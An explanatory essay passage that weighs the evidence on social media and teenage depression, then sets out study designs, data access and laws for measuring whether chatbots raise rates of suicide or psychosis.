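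The best-known critics are the psychologists Candice Odgers, Amy Orben, Andrew Przybylski, Matti Vuorre and Christopher Ferguson. They argue that the link between time online and mental health is small, that heavy use in one year barely predicts symptoms in the next, and that young people are doing well in many countries where they use social media just as much. Odgers also thinks that blaming phones distracts from other causes. In a 2026 talk described in Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, she pointed to parents' mental health and to parental deaths from drug overdoses, which more than doubled between 2011 and 2021.

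The critics don't deny that social media hurts some people. In a survey by Instagram, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance on the platform in the previous week, and Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who disputes that such harms are common. Researchers mainly disagree about depression and anxiety, where they have to separate the platforms' effect from that of everything else in a teenager's life.

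### How can 0.4% and a doubled risk both be right?

Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers in the United States and Britain and concluded in 2019 that digital technology use explains at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing*, Orben explained that she would learn very little about a teenager's wellbeing from knowing how long they spend on devices.

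Haidt and Rausch take a far more alarming figure from one of the same surveys, the UK Millennium Cohort Study. Among 14-year-old girls, those who spent more than five hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one hour.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the association is measured. Suppose 250 of 1,000 girls are heavy users, and 100 of them (40%) are depressed. Among the other 750, 120 (16%) are depressed. The heavy users' risk is 2.5 times as high, but heavy use explains only about 6% of the variation in who is depressed. Guessing that every heavy user is depressed would be wrong for 150 of the 250 and would miss more than half of the depressed girls. A factor that greatly raises relative risk is often a poor predictor, because most people who have it stay well and many people without it fall ill.

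That takes us from a risk of 2.5 to about 6%, still well above 0.4%. The rest of the gap comes from choices about what to measure. In *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her thesis, Orben counted about 604 million defensible analyses of the British data alone, because researchers can combine the survey questions in so many ways. She ran 20,004 of them and reported the middle result, a method known as *specification curve analysis*. This guards against researchers trying many analyses and publishing the most striking one. Twenge and her colleagues had earlier analysed an American survey in a way that gave a more negative result for social media than almost 90% of the alternatives.

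But the middle result depends on which analyses are pooled. Orben's pool included television, computer games and owning a computer, and some of its wellbeing scores came from a questionnaire that asked parents whether their child was obedient and shared toys. The table shows how the typical result for the British survey changes with the choice of analysis. The last row is a rough figure based on a reanalysis by Twenge, Haidt and colleagues, which Haidt and Rausch cite.

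| Analysis | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| All technologies and all outcomes | 0.4% |
| Social media only | 0.9% |
| Teenagers' own answers about their wellbeing | 0.8% |
| Parents' answers about their child | 0.3% |
| After adjusting for family and other traits | 0.1% |
| Girls' social media use, with depression and anxiety only | about 4% |

For boys, the same reanalysis gives about 0.2%. A figure nearer to 4% than 0.4% is therefore more appropriate for the link between social media and depression in girls.

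Even 0.4% isn't necessarily trivial. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. If that correlation reflects a difference between the heaviest-using quarter of teenagers and the rest, and 10% of the rest are depressed, then about 13% of the heaviest users would be. In a large country, that difference would be many thousands of teenagers.

#### Is the association causal?

Neither number shows that social media caused anything. Haidt and Rausch calculated the 2.65 from raw percentages, without adjusting for confounders. If the whole association were causal and about a quarter of girls were heavy users, the attributable fraction would be 29%, meaning that heavy use accounted for 29% of girls' depression. The true figure could be much lower if some girls use social media heavily because they are depressed.

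In the British data, the typical standardised association between technology use and wellbeing shrank from −0.068 to almost zero (−0.005) after Orben adjusted for other traits. Sewall and Parry (2024), in *Social media and youth mental health*, use simulations to argue more generally that models that leave out confounders give biased estimates of social media's harm.

But, as with degrees in the studies of young workers, adjustment can remove part of a real effect. Orben's list included how close teenagers felt to their parents and how much they disliked school. If social media makes a girl argue with her parents and lose interest in school, comparing her only with girls who are just as distant from their parents and dislike school as much hides some of the damage. Family income and the mother's mental health are safer to adjust for, since a teenager's Instagram account is unlikely to change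 them much. The surveys can't show how much of the drop came from each kind of adjustment.

In one American survey, eating potatoes had almost as negative an association with wellbeing as technology use did. Journalists have often repeated this comparison, but it weakens Haidt's case less than it seems to, because the technology measure averaged television with other devices. The association for other devices alone was about 1.7 times as large as the one for potatoes. Still, nobody thinks potatoes make teenagers miserable, so confounding alone can produce a correlation of that size. The association for girls and social media is several times larger, and it would take stronger confounding to explain it.

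### What averaging can hide

A similar argument concerns a 2022 meta-analysis by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, who combined 226 studies of social media and wellbeing. Their overall correlation was 0.01, which is practically zero. Haidt and Rausch point out that the same analysis found correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. (After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, from Haidt's own newsletter, gives 0.12 and 0.13.)

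The overall figure is so low because Hancock and colleagues combined these outcomes with others, such as how connected people feel. If an app made its users feel closer to their friends but also more anxious, the benefit and the harm would cancel out on a single scale of wellbeing, and a researcher would report no association. That average might help someone judge whether the app is good for people overall, but it is the wrong number for explaining a rise in anxiety.

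Averaging across people can also hide harm. A study of more than 270,000 students by Twenge and two colleagues, summarised in World Happiness Report (2026), found that the heaviest users were more likely than light users to give their lives the top score and also more likely to give them a very low one, a pattern that was especially clear among boys. A small difference in averages could therefore mean that many heavy users are thriving while others are doing badly.

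Separating outcomes and groups also raises the risk of chance findings. A researcher who tests girls and boys, five platforms and six outcomes has 60 results to choose from, and about three will be "significant" by chance. The finding for girls and depression is more credible than a chance result, because it has turned up in several countries and Haidt's theory predicts it. But the theory grew partly out of patterns in these American surveys, so the best tests of it use other data.

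Vuorre and Przybylski have faced the same criticism over three studies that compared internet or Facebook use with wellbeing across many countries. *Why Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski Should Not Be Used*, a commentary from Haidt's side of the debate, objects that the studies combined different age groups and technologies, and that Meta helped design one of them. In *Where Science Meets Discourse*, Przybylski and Vuorre reply that they made separate estimates for each country and, in one study, for each year.

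In their reply, the researchers answer the objection about countries well, but not the one about age. Facebook supplied its figures for users aged 13 to 34 as a single group, and the researchers say they never set out to study teenage girls in particular. Such a study could miss harm that Facebook was doing to 13-year-old girls, so it is weak evidence that social media is safe for them.

### Which comes first, the use or the symptoms?

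Researchers try to distinguish harm from reverse causation by following the same teenagers for years. In *Nature* in 2024, Odgers cited such studies to argue that mental health problems lead to heavier use, not the other way round. Haidt and Rausch reply that "clear and consistent evidence" shows that use predicts later depression.

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Puukko and colleagues (2020) | 2,891 Finnish adolescents over six years | Depression predicted slightly more active use later, but use did not predict depression |
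| Heffer and colleagues (2019) | 597 Canadian pupils over one year | Depression predicted later use among girls; use came close to predicting depression among boys |
| Riehm and colleagues (2019) | 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 | More than three hours a day predicted a 60% higher risk of depression and anxiety problems |
| Nagata and colleagues (2025) | American children, from about age 10 | More use than usual predicted slightly more depression a year later, but depression did not predict use |
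| Cheng and colleagues (2025) | 25,600 British pupils aged about 12 to 15 | More use than usual did not predict more symptoms a year later |

Odgers cites the Finnish and Canadian studies, but neither supports her claim as firmly as she suggests. The Finnish researchers asked about activities such as messaging friends and sharing pictures and did not measure time spent scrolling. In the Canadian study, the estimate for boys (0.145) was slightly larger than the statistically significant estimate for girls (0.131). She also cites the meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, but its 24 long-term studies show no clear effect in either direction.

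Haidt and Rausch overstate their side too. After Babel lists three studies as showing that earlier use predicts later depression, but one of them, by Grund and Luciana, tested only whether earlier symptoms predicted later use. It found that they did not, which is evidence against reverse causation but does not show that use causes harm. It also used data from the same American children as the study by Nagata and colleagues, so the two are not independent. The study by Cheng and colleagues is the largest in the table, but Haidt and Rausch mention it only in an endnote, explaining that it appeared while their chapter was in final editing and that they had asked for the data.

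#### Why two similar studies disagree

Like the self-controlled studies of vaccines, the Manchester study and the one by Nagata and colleagues compared people with themselves, so traits that don't change over time can't produce a link. If a girl who normally spends two hours a day on social media reports spending four hours one autumn, the researchers check whether her symptoms a year later are also above her own average.

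Nagata and colleagues found small effects, of 0.07 and 0.09 standard deviations. Their participants were younger than those in the Manchester sample, which could explain why the results differed, since Haidt thinks early puberty is the most sensitive time. But the Manchester sample included 12- and 13-year-old girls, who should also be sensitive by his account. Chance could explain some of the difference, since the lower end of one American estimate was only 0.01.

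The method can miss harm that fades within weeks, because it will be gone by the next yearly survey. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* gives the example of a teenager who spends the spring comparing herself with others, unfollows the accounts and feels better by autumn. The method can also miss damage that builds up slowly. If a girl has used social media heavily since she was ten and has been depressed ever since, the method treats both as part of her usual level and excludes them.

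It can also make phone use look harmful when it isn't. A girl whose classmates start bullying her in September might spend more time online that autumn and be depressed by the following autumn, even if her phone played no part.

Two of the Manchester researchers, Qiqi Cheng and Neil Humphrey, wrote that banning social media for under-16s was unlikely to affect teenagers' mental health in the long term. As Platformer argues, their results do not support a claim that strong. They separated active from passive use and found no significant change among teenagers who did more passive scrolling, but they did not measure what teenagers saw or whom they met. Their study does make it unlikely that an extra hour a day has a large lasting effect on the average British teenager. Together, the cohort studies are consistent with either a small average harm or none.

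### Why have some countries escaped?

If social media had the same effect everywhere, wellbeing should have fallen wherever teenagers use it heavily, and they use it in similar amounts and similar ways around the world. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, compared surveys from 2006–2010 with surveys from 2023–2025. Among under-25s in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the average score people gave their lives fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but young people became happier in 85 of 136 countries.

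This seems to contradict the fall in life satisfaction that Haidt and Rausch report in 40 of 47 countries. The two results come from different surveys, ages and periods, and most of the world's countries did not take part in both PISA rounds. The PISA fall also began in 2015, when many teenagers already had smartphones, so it is weaker evidence about the spread of phones than the number of countries suggests.

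Haidt's side reasonably explains the national pattern by arguing that fast-growing incomes could have hidden the harm in some countries. Comparing the young with adults in the same country partly corrects for this, because income growth helps both. Helliwell and colleagues found that youth wellbeing fell both absolutely and relative to adults only in those four English-speaking countries and in Western Europe. But growth may help the young more than adults, so the comparison can't rule out that it hid harm elsewhere.

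The effect could also differ by country. In the 2022 PISA survey, girls in Western Europe who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost a point lower than those who used it for less than an hour. Elsewhere, the gap for girls was about half as large. For boys, it was nearly half a point in Western Europe and close to zero elsewhere. Data from Latin America, where young people use social media heavily and are relatively happy, suggest that one reason is the type of platform. Using platforms that mainly connect friends is associated with higher happiness there, while using platforms that choose content by algorithm is associated with lower happiness among heavy users.

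These gaps are too small to explain the whole fall in the English-speaking countries. About a quarter of American 13- and 14-year-olds use social media for seven hours a day or more. If that share held for all young people, and heavy use lowered each girl's score by a full point and each boy's by half a point, as in Western Europe, the average would fall by about 0.19 points, or roughly a fifth of the 0.86-point fall. Social media's true share of the fall could be larger, because lighter users may also have been harmed and the calculation leaves out harm to whole groups of friends. It could be smaller if unhappy teenagers choose to use social media more.

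Helliwell and colleagues also conclude that differences in social media use, and in its links to wellbeing, do not account for the large falls. They found that a sense of belonging at school mattered much more. For girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from low to high belonging went with four times the gain in life satisfaction that moving from high to low social media use did. But phones may be one reason fewer pupils feel they belong, so belonging isn't clearly a rival cause. The editors of the World Happiness Report say that heavy social media use doesn't fully explain the decline in these regions but is "an important part of the explanation".

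### Do the rival causes fit any better?

A rival cause should face the same tests as social media: whether it changed at the right time, affected the right ages and was present in the right places. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) lists climate anxiety, economic conditions and greater awareness of mental illness as rival causes. Odgers adds parents' troubles.

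| Suggested cause | Dates | Ages and sexes | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media on smartphones | Fits the rise in depression, but American teenage suicide began rising after 2007 | Fits the larger rise among girls | Fits the English-speaking countries and Western Europe, but not Latin America |
| The 2008–09 recession | Fits the start of the rise in suicide, but not a rise that continued through the recovery | Gives no clear reason for a larger rise among girls | Australia avoided a recession but had one of the large falls |
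| Parents' addiction and mental illness | Overdose deaths rose at the right time | Should affect boys and younger children too | Fits the United States better than Western Europe |
| Climate anxiety | No obvious break around 2012 | Could affect the young more than adults | Doesn't explain why young people elsewhere became happier |
| More awareness and diagnosis | Fits changes in American screening and coding | Screening rules covered girls from age 12 | Can't explain the rise in American suicides |

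None of the causes in the table, including social media, fits all the evidence. Overdoses, for example, are a real cause but too narrow a one. More than 100,000 Americans died of overdoses in 2021, in a country with over 70 million children. Bereavement alone can't have made depression much more common among teenagers in general, although each death suggests that many other parents were living with addiction.

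The critics are right that Haidt's side pays too little attention to these alternatives. But showing that another cause mattered doesn't rule out social media as a cause, since several causes can contribute to the same cases. Nobody has yet used the kind of study done on Facebook and broadband to measure how much each alternative contributed.

### How three official reviews reached different conclusions

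In 2023 and 2024, three American bodies reviewed the evidence. The US Surgeon General called for policies to limit children's access to social media. The National Academies of Sciences concluded that research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. The American Psychological Association took a position in between, saying that social media is not inherently harmful or beneficial.

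Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski found that the three reviews cited 617 different journal articles, and that only four, or 0.6%, appeared in all three. That percentage understates the overlap, because the Surgeon General's report cited only 64 journal articles, which is the most that all three could have shared. Four out of 64 is about 6%, which is still surprisingly low. Twenty-four articles appeared in at least two of the reviews.

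The reviewers mostly chose the same kinds of study. Only 17% of the 355 articles about the effects of social media used methods that could plausibly show causation, and this proportion did not differ significantly between the reviews. The choice of articles therefore probably doesn't explain the different conclusions. However, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski used an AI system to classify the articles from their abstracts, so some may be in the wrong category, and Przybylski is also a party to the dispute.

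A better explanation is that the reviewers placed the burden of proof on different sides. The Surgeon General's report concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe, while the National Academies concluded that there wasn't enough to say it had changed the health of a population. Both conclusions can be true, so whether someone supports restrictions depends on whether they want proof of safety before children use a product or proof of harm before the government steps in.

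### How much proof does a policy need?

Haidt and Rausch ask readers to judge the product safety question by the standard civil juries use, the preponderance of the evidence, which requires only that harm is more likely than not. Criminal juries need proof beyond reasonable doubt, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

The right threshold depends on the costs of being wrong. Let *B* be the benefit of a restriction if social media is harmful, *C* the cost of the restriction if it is harmless, and *p* the probability that it is harmful. Restricting it is worthwhile when

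p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit and the cost are equal, *p* has to be above 50%, the standard of proof in civil cases. If the benefit is four times the cost, *p* only has to be above 20%. Haidt and Rausch argue that a mistaken restriction would do little harm, since children would only have to wait until 16, while a mistaken decision to do nothing would be catastrophic. By that reasoning, the threshold should be well below 50%, so they are asking for more certainty than their argument needs.

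Platformer, which favours stricter limits, accepts that a ban would cut some minority teenagers off from people like them. Critics see greater drawbacks. Odgers expects bans to push children into less regulated corners of the internet and to reduce the pressure on platforms to improve. She also objects that governments might otherwise fund school counsellors and drop-in centres.

The benefit also depends on how well the ban works. Suppose a perfect ban would have a benefit of 4 against a cost of 1, but the actual ban removes only a quarter of the harm. The benefit falls to 1, and the threshold rises from 20% to 50%. If it removed only 5% of the harm at the same cost, the threshold would be 83%. Two people can therefore agree that social media is probably harmful and still disagree about a ban like Australia's.

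### Would we see this evidence even if social media were harmless?

Evidence supports the claim that social media causes depression only if we would be less likely to see that evidence if the claim were false. In a Pew survey, 25% of teenage girls in the United States said that social media harms their mental health. Haidt and Rausch compare this to a food allergy, where people notice a reaction within minutes and can learn the cause from experience. The comparison may hold for a girl who feels worse after looking at a particular account. It holds less well for depression that develops over months. Teenagers have also heard for years that their phones are making them ill, and many would probably blame social media even if it weren't harming them. Reports of sexual advances or blackmail are different, because the event itself is the harm.

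The critics' evidence needs the opposite test, which is whether we would see it even if social media were harmful. The average correlation could be tiny if the harm falls mainly on a minority of girls, and a yearly survey could miss harm that comes and goes between surveys.

The table ranks the evidence for harm from strongest to weakest. "Harmless" here means that social media does not cause depression or anxiety.

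| Evidence | Would we expect it even if social media were harmless? |
|---|---|
| Students' mental health worsened when Facebook reached their colleges | Probably not, unless the colleges that got it first were already on a worse path |
| People who cut down on social media become slightly less depressed | Partly, because people who expect to feel better often report that they do |
| Mental health worsened among girls and young women where broadband arrived | Possibly, because broadband also brought streaming and other reasons to lose sleep |
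| In some cohorts, more use predicts more symptoms a year later | Possibly, because something else, such as bullying, could increase both |
| Heavy-using girls are more than twice as likely to be depressed | Yes, to some extent, because depressed girls may spend more time online |
| Teenage depression rose in many Western countries after smartphones spread | Yes, if another cause changed at about the same time |
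| Teenagers and parents blame social media | Yes, because the belief is already widespread |

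## What study could show whether a chatbot raises the rate of a rare harm?

Social media reached most teenagers before anyone had arranged to measure its effects, so researchers have had to work out afterwards who was using it and when. Better studies of chatbots are still possible because companies release new models and safety features every few months and can choose who gets each one first. Hospitals and coroners could also start recording chatbot use now.

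### Randomising a release

A company could switch on a new safety feature for a random half of its accounts and compare the two halves a year later. Random assignment would deal with confounding and reverse causation, as in the small trials of cutting down on social media. But suicide is so rare that the trial would have to be enormous to detect a difference.

Suppose that 14 in every 100,000 users die by suicide each year, and that the feature would prevent a tenth of those deaths. As in the before-and-after comparison, the difference between the groups has to be about 2.8 times its standard error for an 80% chance of detecting it. The number of users needed in each group is then

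n = 2.8² × (r1 + r2) / (r1 − r2)²

where r1 and r2 are the yearly risks without and with the feature. Here they are 0.00014 and 0.000126, which gives about 11 million. With that many users in each group, we would expect 1,540 suicides without the feature and 1,386 with it. The difference is 154, and chance alone would typically move it by about 54, the square root of 1,540 + 1,386.

| Fall in suicides | Users needed in each group, for a year |
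|---|---|
| 5% | 44 million |
| 10% | 11 million |
| 25% | 1.6 million |
| 50% | 340,000 |

Only the largest companies have 22 million users, and even they couldn't count the deaths from their own logs, because an account whose owner has died looks like one whose owner has lost interest. Researchers would have to match accounts to death records.

If a feature acts only on people in crisis, the trial can be much smaller. The company would assign each user to a group when its detector first flagged one of their conversations. If flagged users had ten times the average risk, about 1.1 million users in each group would be enough. OpenAI's detector flags about 1.2 million people a week for possible suicidal intent.

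A company can also give the feature to everyone, but in a random order. In September 2025 OpenAI announced safety changes for the following 120 days, including sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). If a company made such a change for a random half of its accounts at the start of that period and for the rest at the end, it could compare the two halves in between, and nobody would wait more than four months. Because 120 days is about a third of a year, the comparison would need about 33 million users in each group. The order must be random, because starting with paying customers or the users most at risk would make the groups different from the start.

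These trials compare one version of a chatbot with another. To compare a chatbot with no chatbot, researchers could offer free subscriptions to a random half of a population, but many people would ignore the offer and others would already use chatbots. If the offer raised the share of people using chatbots by 10 percentage points, and use raised a person's risk of suicide by 10%, the risk in the group offered subscriptions would rise by only 1%. Detecting that would take about 1.1 billion people in each group. The design could work for common problems such as depression, but not for suicide.

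### Substitutes for a rare outcome

Researchers often reduce the number of users a trial needs by measuring a *proxy*, a more common event that they expect to rise and fall with the harm. OpenAI's detector flags 150 in every 100,000 users a week, so a trial with about a million users in each group could detect a 10% fall in that rate within one week.

Even when a proxy predicts a harm, a treatment can improve the proxy without preventing the harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to predict death. The drugs did suppress them, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients taking either of two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those taking a placebo.

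Something similar could happen with a chatbot that ends any conversation about suicide. If 50 of the 150 flagged users learned not to mention the subject, the detector would record a fall of a third, although nobody was safer and some people might have lost a source of help. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that such abrupt refusals are harmless. They point out that patients whose psychotherapy ends prematurely tend to do worse, and that callers to crisis lines often improve during the call. They accept that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

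Scores for a chatbot's replies measure harm even less directly. OpenAI estimates that model updates cut the share of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. But clinicians who graded replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, and a better reply doesn't always lead to a better outcome for the user. Many safety tests also last only a few turns, whereas Morrin and colleagues note that harmful exchanges often run to hundreds of messages over days or weeks.

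Morrin and colleagues argue that transcripts are a poor guide to a person's state of mind, because the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. They want researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how strongly they want to continue, then track how they sleep that night. These measures are better proxies for delusion than the chatbot's words, but researchers would still have to show that changing them changes how many people become ill.

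### Linking use to health records

A *case-control study* starts with people who have already suffered the harm, so it needs far fewer participants. Researchers match each person who has had a first psychotic episode (a case) with several people of the same age, sex and region who have not (controls). They then check how much each person used chatbots before the case's first symptoms.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases and 4,000 controls:

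| | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy chatbot use beforehand | 80 | 200 |
| No heavy use | 920 | 3,800 |

The odds of heavy use are 80/920 among the cases and 200/3,800 among the controls, a ratio of 1.65 (95% interval about 1.3 to 2.2). For a rare illness, this *odds ratio* is close to the relative risk. The study also provides the share of cases exposed, here 8%, which Miettinen's version of the attributable fraction requires. If the association is causal, about 3% of the cases (8% × 0.65/1.65) are attributable to heavy use.

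If half of the population used chatbots, a case-control study with about 4,300 suicides (roughly one month's total in the United States) and 17,000 controls could detect a 10% increase in users' risk. But without random assignment, a modest difference in loneliness between users and non-users could also produce a 10% increase. The study would be much more useful for finding out whether a chatbot doubles the risk than whether it raises it by 10%.

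Usage records are better than interviews for this purpose, because people who have been ill, and their relatives, search their memories for a cause. *Visual content and thematic analyses of images shared on social media*, a study of images that young British patients shared before and after self-harm, also favours data from real accounts over self-report. In many countries, people can demand a copy of their own data and pass it to researchers, an approach known as *data donation*.

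Donated chat logs have so far come mainly from people who believe a chatbot harmed them. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* describes research on nearly 400,000 messages from 19 such people. Logs this detailed can show how a delusion develops during a conversation. To learn whether such conversations raise the risk of psychosis, researchers would also need logs from similar people who stayed well.

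Asking for consent after the harm can create a false association. Suppose chatbots made no difference, and 10% of both cases and controls were heavy users. If 60% of the heavy users who fell ill agreed to share their records, and 40% of everyone else did, the odds ratio would be 1.5 instead of 1.

Researchers can avoid this by asking for consent before anyone falls ill. If 30 in every 100,000 people have a first episode each year, a million consenting users would produce about 300 cases a year. Researchers would then need to open usage records only for those 300 people and their controls.

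A smaller group is enough if its members are at high risk. The British study 3S-YP follows young psychiatric patients' use of social media and smartphones to see what precedes an episode of self-harm. *Factors that affect clinical youth engagement in digital mental health research* reports interviews with 16 participants, who were generally comfortable answering sensitive questions through remote digital tools. They had already agreed to join, so people who refused might feel differently. The study's results would also apply only to young people already in psychiatric care.

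### Asking every patient

Hospitals could collect some of this information without the companies' help. The Vanderbilt and Danish notes mentioned chatbots only if someone happened to bring them up. If a clinic asked every new patient the same question about chatbot use, including those who came in with a broken wrist, researchers could compare use across diagnoses.

The wording of questions about chatbot use would matter a great deal. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England said they used chatbots for that purpose. A Pew survey cited in the Virginia legislature's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots at all. A question about mental health support might also miss the San Francisco patient, who went to ChatGPT to find a digital version of her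 brother. A better question would ask how often the person uses chatbots, for how long, at what time of day and for what purpose.

Death investigators could ask the same questions of the families of people who died by suicide. They would also need answers about people of similar ages who died in other ways, such as in road accidents. Those answers would be harder to get, because the police have little reason to examine the phone of someone killed by a lorry.

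Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians briefly report episodes they suspect a chatbot contributed to, and that researchers link donated transcripts to later admissions, changes of medication and self-harm. They say this would move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". The clinicians' reports can't do that alone, since they would be another collection of case reports. The denominators would have to come from routine questions or linked records.

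### Checks to build in beforehand

A *negative control* is an outcome that the product could not plausibly affect but that the same biases would affect. Homicide was the negative control in the studies of *13 Reasons Why*. In a case-control study of chatbots and psychosis, researchers could run the same analysis for appendicitis. If heavy users also had 1.4 times the odds of appendicitis, they would probably differ from other people in some way the matching had missed, such as how readily they go to hospital.

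For example, much of the flu vaccine's apparent benefit to older Americans arose because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. Vaccinated people were much less likely to die in winter than unvaccinated people, but Lisa Jackson and colleagues reported in 2006 that the vaccinated group was also about 60% less likely to die in the months before flu season, when the vaccine could not have been protecting them.

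A negative control can reveal only the biases it shares with the harm. Appendicitis rates could reveal differences in hospital use but not in loneliness, which affects depression and probably doesn't affect appendicitis. Researchers would therefore want several negative controls.

Researchers should also publish their analysis plan before they see the results. As with the surveys of teenagers, someone who can choose among several definitions of heavy use and several periods before the illness will often find a statistically significant result by chance. The plan would fix the main definition of heavy use, the period, the outcome and the groups to examine separately, such as people with a family history of psychosis.

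Publishing the study plan in advance matters even more when a company runs the study. If Meta had registered its 2020 trial of leaving Facebook for a week, outsiders would have known to expect a result.

### Who holds the data, and who pays

OpenAI has published estimates for psychosis, suicidal intent and emotional reliance among ChatGPT users, putting emotional reliance at 0.15% of weekly users. These estimates don't count hospital admissions or deaths. Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, reports that researchers in several fields are frustrated by how hard it is to get the data they need, and argues that they shouldn't have to wait for lawsuits to reveal it.

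*From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing independent researchers inside technology companies and adding records of technology use to existing long-term studies of children. It recommends replacing self-reported screen time with behavioural data, and running randomised experiments wherever these are ethical and practical. It would start with exploratory work and natural experiments to find out which uses of AI matter. But if a feature reaches everyone before the randomised experiments begin, there will be no unexposed group for comparison. Companies could randomise releases while the exploratory work goes on.

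Researchers need to disclose their interests, whichever side they are on. Two of the team, Przybylski and Vuorre, contribute to a research collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, and Vuorre has served as an unpaid panel member for Meta. OpenAI has announced a partnership with the American Psychological Association, which also advises the public on the risks of AI. On the other side, campaign groups that want stricter laws help to run the AI Psychological Research Coalition. These ties are a good reason to publish study plans in advance and let others check the data, though they don't make anyone's findings wrong.

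The coalition began in early 2026, and Fairplay (2026), one of the campaign groups behind it, invited adults to send in their stories if they had noticed marked changes in themselves or others after prolonged chatbot use. That collection will have the same weaknesses as the earlier ones. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that participants at the coalition's first conference, in October 2026, agreed on seven areas of research, one of which covers mental illness, crises and deaths. They also planned a regularly updated review of the evidence and shared research infrastructure. The infrastructure could help most with rare harms, if it gives researchers access to usage records.

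Privacy need not prevent such studies. A trusted organisation can match the company's users to health service records by name and birth date, then replace those details with random codes before any researcher sees the file. To estimate a rate, researchers need to know when and how long each person used the chatbot, but not what they wrote. Morrin and colleagues, who want to study transcripts, recommend secure research environments, strict access controls and keeping identities separate from the data.

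### When is it wrong to withhold a safety feature?

In the trial of 11 million users per group, withholding a feature that prevents a tenth of suicides would result in about 154 preventable deaths. A staggered release would not avoid these deaths, because 33 million people waiting 120 days go without the feature for about as much total time as 11 million people waiting a year.

Releasing an untested feature to everyone has risks too. If it raised users' risk of suicide by 10%, the company would probably never find out without a comparison group. A trial is justified when informed people are unsure whether the feature helps, as they are about abrupt refusals and probably about reminders to take a break.

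Every user in a trial who describes a plan to kill themselves should get a crisis line's number, and the trial should compare what the chatbot does next. A company should not make its chatbot more sycophantic for random members of the public to see how many become delusional. Morrin and colleagues suggest supervised, low-risk experiments that test different levels of sycophancy on people who have joined a research pool. On a live product, the company could test a version that is less sycophantic than the current one.

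Any trial of this size also needs an independent committee that can review deaths as they accumulate and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. Each extra look at the data raises the chance of a false alarm, so the plan should set a stricter threshold for stopping early.

Users should know that such trials happen. In 2014 Facebook published an experiment in which it had altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's feeds without telling them, and the outcry made companies warier of publishing such work. Asking each of 22 million people for consent may be impractical, but a company can announce the trial, let people opt out and submit the plan to an outside ethics board.

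### What the law requires

American state legislatures considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and passed 16 into law, according to the Virginia legislature's report. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they have referred users to crisis services. That number will rise if more users are in danger or if the company gets better at noticing them. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and monitor their chatbots' effects on children, but the order doesn't give researchers access to data.

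In Britain, the Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, obtain information from services covered by the Act when a coroner is investigating a child's death. This helps establish what happened to one child. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make rules on researchers' access to data, but doesn't itself create a right of access.

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring companies to share data on harm. Its AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths. Companies can report only the deaths they hear of and connect to their models, so this will produce more case reports. The Digital Services Act is more useful for estimating rates, because approved researchers can request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks such as harm to mental health. The Act covers a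 chatbot only if the European Commission has designated it, or a search service within it, as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, researchers would receive only the usage data, and would have to negotiate separately with each country for health records to link to it.
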